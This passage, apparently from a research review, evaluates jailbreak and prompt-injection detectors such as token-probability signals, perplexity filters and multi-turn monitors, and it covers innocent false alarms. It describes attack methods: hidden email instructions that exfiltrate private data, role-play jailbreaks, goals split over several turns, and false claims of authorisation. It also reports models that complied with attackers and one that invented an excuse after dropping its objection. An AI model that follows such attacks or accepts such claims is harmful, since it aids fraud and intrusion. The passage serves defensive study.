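On Vicuna, the jailbreaks scored slightly lower than harmless prompts. The threshold was 0.26 and three quarters of the jailbreaks scored 0.24 or less, so SENTRY flagged at most a quarter of them, about the same share as for harmless prompts. The recall in the table is higher, at 33%, most likely because Vicuna answered 86% of the plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak and the researchers seem to have counted those answers as attacks. This probably also affects the figures for Mistral and the DeepSeek model, which answered most plainly harmful requests too.

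Rubenbauer and colleagues expected their method to fail on Vicuna because it depends on safety training. Chen and colleagues found a reversal on the same model with a different attack, and SPD raised more false alarms on Vicuna than on either Llama model. Signals of this kind are therefore fairly likely to be least reliable on the models that most need protection.

On Falcon3, the signal reversed because every jailbreak in the 50-prompt test failed, but it may still be possible to tell failed jailbreaks from plainly harmful requests. The middle half of the scores ran from 0.07 to 0.11 for refused jailbreaks and from 0.01 to 0.03 for plainly harmful requests. An operator who first found refusals with a keyword search might then recognise failed jailbreaks by their less confident refusals. This would help to find accounts that keep attempting jailbreaks, but the evidence comes from one model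 and one wrapper, and nobody seems to have tested the idea.

### The comparison with Llama Guard

SENTRY had a higher F1 than Llama Guard on six of the seven models in the table, but Llama Guard received only the first ten tokens of each reply. Llama Guard classifies text by its meaning, and a jailbroken reply that starts with "Sure, here is the answer in Cipher Code" has nothing harmful in it yet. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard needs much more text to work.

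The comparison shows that SENTRY can raise an alarm earlier, which saves computation. It doesn't show that SENTRY is more accurate than a classifier that reads the whole exchange. Even with ten tokens, Llama Guard had higher precision on six of the seven models. An operator who can wait for a longer reply would need a test in which Llama Guard gets the prompt and a few hundred tokens of output.

SENTRY needs less access to the model than SPD does. It uses only the log-probability of each chosen token, so it could run through a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities. Rubenbauer and colleagues didn't test this because these interfaces charge for use.

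### Signals from the prompt alone

Two recent methods look for attacks in the prompt, before a model begins its reply. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9, and uses the probabilities of the ten digits at the first token. If the model gives 60% to "8" and 40% to "9", the grade is 8.4. The model also grades how benign the prompt is. A benign grade of 1 counts as 8 on the malicious scale, and the final score is the average of the two grades, 8.2. Because the question defines what a high number means, this score shouldn't reverse between models as SENTRY's does. But SelfGrader needs two extra calls to a model, whereas SENTRY and SPD use probabilities from the reply itself.

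Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy at eight depths inside the model for each position in the prompt. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers and normally calculates next-token probabilities only after the last one. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies that final calculation to the output of earlier layers.

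They then compared summaries of those values' overall level, such as the average or maximum, with summaries of their trend, meaning whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the prompt. Suppose the entropies at four positions are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. The average is 4.1, and reversing the order would not change it. Monotonicity, one measure of trend, is the share of steps that go in the expected direction, which is two of three here if that direction is down. Kendall's τ, another measure, compares every pair of positions. Entropy falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so τ is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. Reversing the order would change τ to +0.67.

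About two thirds of the way through the layers, trends usually separated harmful from harmless prompts better than averages did. The table gives AUCs for one pair of data sets.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Monotonicity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

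Monotonicity's advantage over average entropy depends on the layer. Across all six pairs of data sets in the main comparison, average entropy at the final layer had an AUC of 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen3, close to the 0.94 for monotonicity at the chosen middle layer. Entropy tended to fall through harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen3 but to rise on Gemma, so an operator would have to measure the direction for each model before using the detector.

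This signal probably has a different cause from the one in the first words of a reply. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the chat and safety training that would make them refuse. Most of the harmful prompts were also plain requests with no jailbreak. AdvBench, for example, is a list of harmful goals that Candogan and colleagues used to build their attacks. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any model would answer the harmful prompts.

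The method may instead have picked up differences in style, length or subject between the data sets. The researchers acknowledge that entropy depends partly on prompt length, and they leave a comparison with simple detectors of length and topic to future work. In a test that strengthens this concern, they replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless or borderline requests from JailbreakBench on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 on Gemma, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Against one set of harmful prompts, the AUC on Llama was 0.09, which means the method nearly always scored the JailbreakBench prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

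Nikolenko and colleagues describe their work as a diagnosis of where the signal lies and don't claim it is a finished detector. To use the signal, an operator would need the model's internal activations at every prompt token, which commercial interfaces don't return.

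## Unusual input text, and attacks written in ordinary language

A perplexity filter checks the prompt for attacks without using the model's internal activations. The operator scores the prompt with any language model that reports token probabilities, such as GPT-2 (a small open model from 2019), and flags text to which it assigns a very low probability. Researchers proposed this in 2023, soon after GCG appeared, because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish. It has probably been tested more than any other token-level detector. It still works on the attacks it was designed for, but those attacks now seem to be a small part of the problem.

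### Whole prompts and windows

The simplest filter calculates one perplexity for the whole prompt. Suppose a request of 10 tokens has an average negative log-probability of 3, which is a perplexity of about 20. An attacker adds a 20-token suffix with an average of 9, or a perplexity of about 8,100. The average over all 30 tokens is 7, so the prompt has a perplexity of about 1,100, and a threshold of 1,000 catches it. If the same suffix follows an 80-token request that also averages 3, the overall average falls to 4.2 and the perplexity to 67, and the filter misses it.

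A windowed filter avoids this dilution by splitting the prompt into chunks of, say, ten tokens and flagging the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. The suffix's two chunks have a perplexity of about 8,100 however long the request is. But a windowed filter can also flag harmless prompts that contain a short stretch of unusual text. If a 200-token question includes a ten-token web address with an average of 7.5, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 25, while the chunk with the address has one of about 1,800. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens instead of chunks, taking their neighbours into account.

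Very short prompts are a problem for both versions because they contain little ordinary text to balance one odd token. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that misspelling "good" as "goodd" in "This film is good" raises the GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

### The first tests, in 2023

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the perplexity filter against GCG on five open models, using each model to score its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, because the filter was meant to catch only the GCG suffixes and leave plainly worded harmful requests to the models' safety training.

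The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on all five models. The whole-prompt filter did too, except on ChatGLM, where it missed about 1%. Even without a filter, only 4% of these attacks succeeded on ChatGLM and 12% on MPT. A prompt filter can therefore detect failed attempts, which SENTRY tends to miss because it scores the reply.

On average, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts, and the windowed filter wrongly flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate was 2.5% on ChatGLM but 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues called it "untenable" to drop one harmless query in ten. They suggested checking flagged prompts further instead of rejecting them, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

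In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) collected a much larger set of about 175,000 harmless prompts, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and searches for program code. GPT-2 gave nearly 90% of their GCG prompts a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored about ten times as high as the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

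To reduce the false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. A GCG prompt is never very short, because it consists of a complete request and a suffix, so the classifier could learn to ignore short prompts with high perplexity. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. Its F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a plain threshold of 1,000. These scores imply one or two false alarms among some 26,000 harmless prompts.

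The same arithmetic suggests that even the plain threshold flagged no more than about 0.6% of the harmless prompts, roughly a tenth of the rate Jain and colleagues found. The two studies used different scoring models, thresholds and prompts, and two thirds of the harmless prompts in the larger set came from a single collection of instructions. Neither rate would necessarily hold on a real service. Because attacks made up only 1.4% of the test set, a false-positive rate of 0.6% would still make nearly a third of the alarms false.

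The choice of scoring model may matter most for people who don't write in English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, reports that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probability estimates for other languages. An operator could use a newer multilingual model, but would then have to choose the threshold again.

Adding prompt length did not help the classifier detect jailbreaks that people had written by hand. It missed all 23 in the test set, which were written for GPT-4 in ordinary prose and had a similar perplexity to harmless prompts. The sample was small, but the method's main limit was clear within months of its invention.

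### Google's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind included a perplexity filter among eight defences it tested for Gemini (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). In the attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email. When the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the hidden instructions tell the model to send private information to the attacker. This isn't a jailbreak, since the user is innocent and the attacker isn't asking for forbidden content, but the filter works the same way, except that it scores the email instead of the user's prompt.

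The filter detected most attacks from Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 75% with no false positives on a set of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 68% with a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 90% of attacks developed on an open model and then tried on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

Shi and colleagues also tried several window sizes and found that 20 tokens worked best. With that window, the filter caught 81% of attacks with no false positives, or 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Those detection rates match 17 and 19 attacks out of 21, so the sample may have been very small. If it was 21, the true detection rate at the second setting could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 97%.

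The false-positive rates apply only to emails. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every subject. A programming assistant using the email threshold could raise far more false alarms.

The filter performed poorly against two other attacks, TAP and Actor Critic, which write their instructions in natural language. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless material, a rate they considered high. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

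Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks. The table shows how often each attack got a passport number out of the two models, with no filter or other outside defence. The attacks made the model send an email or create a calendar event.

| Attack | Style of text | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Random-looking tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
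| Actor Critic | Natural language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP | Natural language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

Training nearly eliminated the attack that a perplexity filter can detect but left much of the threat from the other two. On a model like Gemini 2.5, the filter would mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway. That could still help identify attackers but would add little protection. The same may be true for jailbreaks if safety training has made newer models similarly resistant to gibberish suffixes, though this experiment didn't test that.

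Attackers can also optimise their prompts to evade a filter they know about. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a constraint that attacks must now satisfy in practice.

### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

A later audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), tested attacks that were fluent from the start. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts used role-play, invented characters, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. In one, plane crash survivors must answer villagers' questions about weapons and drugs in exchange for food. The researchers ran the prompts on six recent open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

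The perplexity detector never fired in 3,000 records, while 346 jailbreaks succeeded. These records provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would, because they come from 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds, and a detector that doesn't fire at its lowest threshold can't fire at the four higher ones.

The outcome also follows partly from how Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study, as fluent text with a perplexity in the ordinary range. A perplexity filter can't catch such text without also flagging many harmless prompts. They accept that the filter works on the attacks it was made for and call the result a failure of deployment, not design. The audit is most useful as evidence that such prompts are easy to find and still work on some current models. Without any defence, Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of the 100 prompts and Phi-4 with 24, while the other four models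 refused them all.

It's also unclear how closely the audit's filter resembled the one from 2023. The audit used thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, which are almost certainly not plain perplexities, since nearly any English prompt would score above 2. They may be multiples of some baseline. The audit doesn't report separate results for the classifier that also used prompt length, though that classifier had already failed on handwritten jailbreaks.

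A separate rule removed 803 of the 3,000 records (27%), even though their perplexity was below the threshold. Pratap and colleagues call it a token-ratio heuristic, a rule of thumb that compares quantities of tokens, and mention a sliding window of ten tokens. They don't say which tokens it counts or what ratio triggers it. These removals aren't evidence that perplexity works, but they show that the filter as a whole had some effect.

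The rule doesn't seem to have picked out the dangerous prompts. Without a defence, 13.3% of attempts succeeded. Removing a random 27% of the prompts would have cut this to about 9.8%, but the rate with the filter was 11.5%. This comparison is rough because the results varied between runs. On Gemma 4, for example, 5% of attempts succeeded with the filter and none without it, even though removing prompts can't make more attempts succeed. This test also included no harmless prompts, so the rule might remove just as many of those.

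Pratap and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a harmful goal over four turns of conversation, with each turn looking fairly innocent. The attacks succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations, including some with each model that had refused all the single prompts. A monitor that added up a harmfulness score from turn to turn flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations.

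The audit counts the alarms in the second group as false positives. But those conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so many of the alarms may have been correct if the aim was to detect attempts. The monitor was still little use for finding successful jailbreaks, because the conversations it flagged were slightly less likely to contain one.

### Prompts recovered from real attackers

Public collections of jailbreaks may not resemble what attackers type. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published more direct evidence in August 2026. It analysed prompt logs from the computers of people who had used AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, mostly for hacking, fraud or vulnerability research. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

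Talos found that users usually claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment they were attacking. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws, or as a hacking competition. Some split a project into parts that each looked harmless, or saved a note in the tool's memory saying that all targets had been approved in advance. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

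In one case, a user who wanted software for flooding a target with traffic said he was testing the defences of his own home network. The model wrote the basic tool and began to object only later, when the user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By then he had most of what he needed. In another case, a model objected that a mass mailing would deceive people who had never signed up for the service. When the user claimed the recipients were former members, the model withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for the evidence against him.

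A perplexity filter, which measures how likely the words are, couldn't distinguish true claims of authorization from false ones, because a security tester with a real contract would write much the same sentence as a criminal. A service could check the claim by asking for proof.

The filter might still flag some of the logs for other reasons. One attacker wrote mostly in colloquial Turkish, another made frequent typing errors, and much of the work involved code and web addresses. All of these can raise perplexity under a model like GPT-2. But many harmless developers write the same way, so most of these flags would be false alarms.

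Talos did not measure perplexity or count how often each method appeared, so we can't calculate a detection rate from its findings. The sample is also likely to be biased, because people who expose their own logs are probably less careful than average, and more careful attackers might use more elaborate prompts. We also can't infer much from coding tools about people who ask a chatbot for help with weapons or drugs. Still, judging by the logs, attackers can often succeed without unusual text, and most people presumably try the easy method first.

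The models' own objections are the more promising signal in these logs. Several models repeatedly objected or asked for proof of authorisation, and the users responded by restating their claims, rewording the request or, in one case, switching to an uncensored model. An operator could search for accounts that keep making new claims of permission after a refusal. This would need a system that can interpret the conversation, and it would also flag some honest users. Talos describes one apparently legitimate researcher who used a model to document more than 40 possible flaws for a real bug-bounty programme. The model cooperated, but a more cautious one might have asked for proof several times.

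## Loops and long outputs with no attacker

Innocent use often produces unusual text, which attackers often don't need. A model can get stuck in a loop on a maths problem, a fault in the provider's software can scramble replies, and some customers need very long or repetitive output. Researchers have measured loops in reasoning models fairly well. Providers have published the causes and dates of several faults, but they rarely say what share of traffic was affected.

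### Loops on ordinary maths problems

Serving software can take the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A higher temperature makes the draw more random, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to how low temperatures make models write generic, repetitive text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) write in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that the problem eased as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models.

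They gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school maths contest, and collected 20 replies to each problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a reply as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. For six of the models, they also tried a looser rule that required a run of only 10 tokens to appear at least 10 times. The table shows the results at a temperature of zero.

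| Model | Looping, strict rule | Looping, loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

When the researchers read the replies that only the loose rule had flagged, they found that nearly all were false positives, usually because the model had reused a long formula. On QwQ-32B, around nine in ten of the replies the loose rule flagged would not have been loops, regardless of whether an attacker was involved.

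Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family, and hard problems usually caused more loops than easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its replies to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its replies to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped in 43% and 45% of replies overall, looped more on easy problems because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it.

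Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, which is why most developers of these models recommend a fairly high setting. But it didn't fully fix the length. The two OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer replies than QwQ-32B, whose outputs they had learned from. A length alarm could therefore still go off after the loops had gone.

### Why a hard problem can cause a loop

Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model loops when it hasn't learned the next useful step well enough. Suppose that at some point in a proof, 70% of the training examples take the correct next step and 30% restate a known fact. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it divides the 70% among all five and gives each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely choice. Greedy decoding picks it, the model returns to much the same position, and greedy decoding picks it again.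 Self-reinforcement then makes the loop harder to leave.

The researchers showed this with small models trained on an artificial path-finding task, and they acknowledge that real reasoning is more complicated. One test on real models supports the explanation. They cut off a reply by OpenThinker3-1.5B where the final loop began, then had that model and QwQ-32B each continue it five times with greedy decoding. All five of the small model's continuations looped, and none of QwQ-32B's did. The test covered only one problem, but it suggests that the text alone did not force the loop.

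A model can also loop while seeming to make progress. In another example, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. Each pass contained a long stretch of reasoning, so a detector that looks only for short repeated phrases might miss this kind of loop.

### Loops on long calculations and puzzles

The type of task can matter as much as the model. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 prompts designed to cause loops without adversarial text. Some ask for a square root or a long division to hundreds of digits, and others are many-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. For comparison, the researchers also used 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, an existing test. They ran the open models with a mild repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared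 less likely.

| Model | LoopBench, temperature 0.1 | LoopBench, 0.6 | LoopBench, 1.0 | SuperGPQA, 0.1 | SuperGPQA, 0.6 | SuperGPQA, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.1% | 62.0% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.9% | 50.0% | 13.6% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.7% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.1% | 22.4% | 25.1% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
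| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% | 20.8% | 20.9% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |

A higher temperature helped less here than it did on the AIME problems. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, loops of whole sentences fell from 61% of replies at the lowest temperature to 4% at the highest. Loops of digits were more persistent, and on Phi-4-reasoning they rose from 20% to 39%.

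The commercial models looped less. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, looped on 5% to 7% of LoopBench prompts at their default settings. On SuperGPQA, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the only one of the six commercial models that looped, on one or two questions in 200. The other five never looped, but zero in 200 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean many loops on a busy service.

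Some of the digit loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count a repeated string of digits as a loop if it runs to more than 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample prompts asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct reply should end in 700 zeros. If the model writes one digit per token, the rule would flag it. It is unclear how many other prompts have this problem, but an operator using a similar rule could make the same mistake.

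Studies are also hard to compare because their definitions and settings differ. Duan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 17% of the 2025 AIME problems at a temperature of 0.1, while Pipis and colleagues found that it looped on 49% of problems from two years of the contest at a temperature of zero. Only Duan and colleagues used a repetition penalty, and they tested the model on just 30 problems. An operator would need to measure the normal loop rate on the service's own model and settings.

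### Probabilities inside a loop

Duan and colleagues also recorded token probabilities on two models. When a loop began, entropy fell sharply towards zero and the chosen tokens became almost certain. SENTRY and similar detectors raise an alarm when tokens are unlikely, so a loop would make a reply look more normal to them if they scored past its opening. An alarm on very low entropy should catch loops, but it would presumably go off whether an attack or a difficult sum caused them.

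The researchers tried interrupting these replies with an instruction to stop and give the answer. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this let the model finish its reasoning in 80% of sentence loops, or 88% when an early-warning method triggered the instruction before the loop set in. An operator could try something similar before treating a loop as abuse. Honest users would often get an answer, and the operator could still log the loop.

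### A batch job that looked like an attack

Loops also occur in business software. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system at Shenzhen Sunline Tech that used a model with greedy decoding to explain the code behind financial transactions. In 75% to 80% of runs, the model got stuck in a loop and kept writing until it reached the token limit. Processing then took 40 to 160 minutes instead of the usual 28.

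The loops occurred in three routine tasks: writing out business rules, listing which parts of a program call which others, and drawing diagrams in a text-based format. When drawing diagrams, for example, the model produced valid code and then repeated the closing line.

The company stopped the loops with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and compares their overall probability. This is surprising because Holtzman and colleagues had found that beam search could itself cause repetition. The results may differ because of when the search ends. None of the outputs looped when a setting stopped the search once it had enough complete candidates, but 60% still looped without that setting. A penalty on tokens that had already appeared fixed only the business rules, and Zhang and colleagues caution that aggressive repetition penalties can damage legitimate output. The company had also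 found that an intermediate program wasn't passing sampling settings to the model correctly.

Wang and colleagues report only their own company's experience, so the 75% to 80% figure is weak evidence of how common such loops are elsewhere. But if the company had used a commercial API, the provider would have seen one account repeatedly send similar prompts and receive replies that reached the cap, and a resource-exhaustion attack could produce much the same pattern.

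### Faults in the provider's systems

The next table lists some faults that providers have acknowledged. Most of the details come from OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Dates | Known share of traffic | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote nonsense | 20–21 February 2024 | Not given | Reports of odd replies |
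| ChatGPT returned blank replies | 19 February 2025, for 91 minutes | Not given | Not given |
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025, with a fix from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | User reports |
| Claude produced out-of-place tokens | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not given | Investigation after user reports |
| Claude sometimes lost its most likely token | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Not given | Anthropic noticed it on one model, users on another |
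| Gemini repeated insults about itself | June and August 2025, at least | Under 1% of Gemini traffic | Posts on X |

The 2024 ChatGPT fault began with a change meant to improve the service. On some configurations of graphics processors, the software made calculation errors that led it to choose the wrong tokens. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) mentions invented words and incomplete sentences. OpenAI's status page shows about seven and a half hours between the first notice and the all-clear, while Gizmodo puts the end nine hours later.

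Anthropic's second fault is the most relevant to detectors based on token probabilities. A software error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. A filter that scored the text with a separate model would probably have flagged these characters, but a detector that relied on Claude's own log-probabilities might have missed them because the error had given them high probabilities.

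The third fault, a compiler bug, could have had the opposite effect. It sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, so the software had to pick a less likely one. If the operator had logged the probabilities from before the removal, SENTRY's score would have gone up with no attacker present. These effects are inferences from Anthropic's description, since the company didn't publish any log-probabilities.

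Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters when it deploys new software. Some anomaly signals may be more useful for finding faults than for finding jailbreaks.

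Of the faults in the table, only Gemini's is known to have involved loops. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) quotes a reply in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, and eventually the universe. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, described this as an "infinite looping bug". Each sentence differed from the last by only a word or two, so a rule that required exact copies of ten or more tokens could have missed this part of the reply. According to Windows Central (2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic. That is an upper limit, but the bug could still have been more common in that traffic than jailbreaks.

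A spike in total traffic can also come from inside the company. The blank ChatGPT replies of February 2025 began with a misconfigured internal experiment that overloaded OpenAI's servers. An alarm on total requests would have gone off, but an alarm on long replies would not have, because the replies were blank.

### Customers who need long output

Many ordinary requests need long or repetitive output. The task in one LoopBench prompt is to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, and the answer can be either a general pattern or the full list of 1,048,575 moves. The list would be extremely repetitive because only six moves are possible between three rods. At five tokens per move, it would also be about 40 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's output cap. A model that tried to write it would hit the cap and look like the target of an attack.

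Business requests can have the same effect on a smaller scale. A request for 5,000 rows of invented test data, at 20 tokens a row, needs 100,000 tokens of output. Tables repeat their formatting, and long programs repeat names and whole lines. Translations are easier to recognise because their length depends on the source text's length. An operator could compare output with input and avoid flagging a 30,000-token translation of a 30,000-token document, though that comparison would not help with test data requested in one sentence.

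Agents carry out tasks by calling a model many times. If an agent makes 300 calls over several hours, each with 600 tokens of output, every reply is below VerbosityGuard's 661-token threshold, but the account has used 180,000 output tokens. An alarm on the account's total would go off, while an alarm on single replies would not. An agent that keeps retrying a failed command might also repeat itself across calls, and a loop detector that examines each reply separately would miss the repetition.

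These sizes are only illustrations. The share of customers who do such work will differ greatly between a coding service and a shopping assistant, and the loop rates from exams and puzzles can't be used to estimate it.

Stolen credentials can produce a similar spike. A thief with a company's API key can use it to write software or resell access while the company pays the bill. This is misuse, but the thief doesn't have to ask for anything the model would refuse. The output might even be normal in length and wording, with only the account's total being unusual. Outsiders can't easily estimate how many such thefts occur, because the evidence is mostly in the provider's and victim's logs.

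### Telling the causes apart

None of these studies and incident reports tested a way to separate attacks from innocent anomalies, so the following is inference. A serving fault should affect many unrelated accounts at about the same time, often soon after the provider changes something. An attack is more likely to be confined to one account, or to a group of accounts that send similar prompts. An operator could begin by checking whether the anomaly began soon after a deployment and how many accounts it affected.

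Neither check is reliable by itself. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one misrouted message, and some were affected much more than others. In the logs, a fault like this could appear to follow particular users. Timing can also be misleading. The routing error began on 5 August but became much worse after a routine change on 29 August, and Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

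Shenzhen Sunline Tech's loops would also have been confined to one account and one family of prompts, though nobody was attacking anything. Conversely, if someone publishes a jailbreak that works, people may try it from many unrelated accounts on the same day.

Comparing platforms might help distinguish a fault from an attack. Anthropic's out-of-place tokens affected its own API but not the same models on Amazon's or Google's cloud services. A prompt that exploits the model itself would probably work on all of them, unless their filters or settings differed. To detect stolen credentials, the operator could look for a sudden change in the account's location, choice of model and type of work, but a company that had just launched a new product might show some of the same changes.

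The operator could also run the prompt again. If a loop disappears at a higher temperature, the original settings probably contributed to it, though an attack may also depend on temperature. If the reply is normal on another server, a fault is more likely. But Anthropic's compiler bug could corrupt one reply to a prompt and not the next, so a single normal reply proves little. Attacks like ReasoningBomb, which look like hard but legitimate questions, would be even harder to identify.

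## False alarms in production and what they cost

Harmless use can produce every anomaly an operator might watch for, so an alarm's precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are in real traffic. Few companies publish figures on this. The best public evidence comes from an academic data set and from Anthropic's accounts of its own safeguards.

### How common jailbreaks are

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, covering February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a public, unfiltered chat service. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation, although the researchers describe the data as real user interactions. They took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which jailbreaks worked, and drew ten a day, favouring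 those with the most votes or the fastest-rising votes. Another 900 jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Most templates had no harmful question attached, so the researchers added one.

Jailbreaks make up about 17% of this data set because the researchers chose to sample that many. An operator can't use the figure to estimate how common jailbreaks are in real traffic.

Their work also produced a more useful figure, an estimate of how common jailbreaks are among real users' prompts. Before treating the WildChat prompts as harmless, they ran them through Mistral, a small open model, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to find toxic replies. They read the 1,200 prompts that produced such replies and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of the full sample. This is a minimum, because the search would have missed any jailbreak that Mistral refused. The figure is also old and comes from a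 service open to anyone, whose users may have experimented more than a company's customers would.

More than 95% of the toxic replies were unrelated to jailbreaks. Mistral sometimes answered harmful questions asked without any trick, and the moderation tool sometimes flagged harmless words such as "wound". An operator who treated every toxic reply as a successful jailbreak would have had about 21 false alarms for each correct detection.

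The other published figures are alarm rates, which include false alarms and leave out missed attacks, so they can't serve as a base rate. For illustration, the calculations below use a base rate of 0.1%, or one successful jailbreak per 1,000 responses.

### A classifier that retrains itself

Piet and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to classify prompts, using human labels for the first month of data. When they left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months as new templates became popular.

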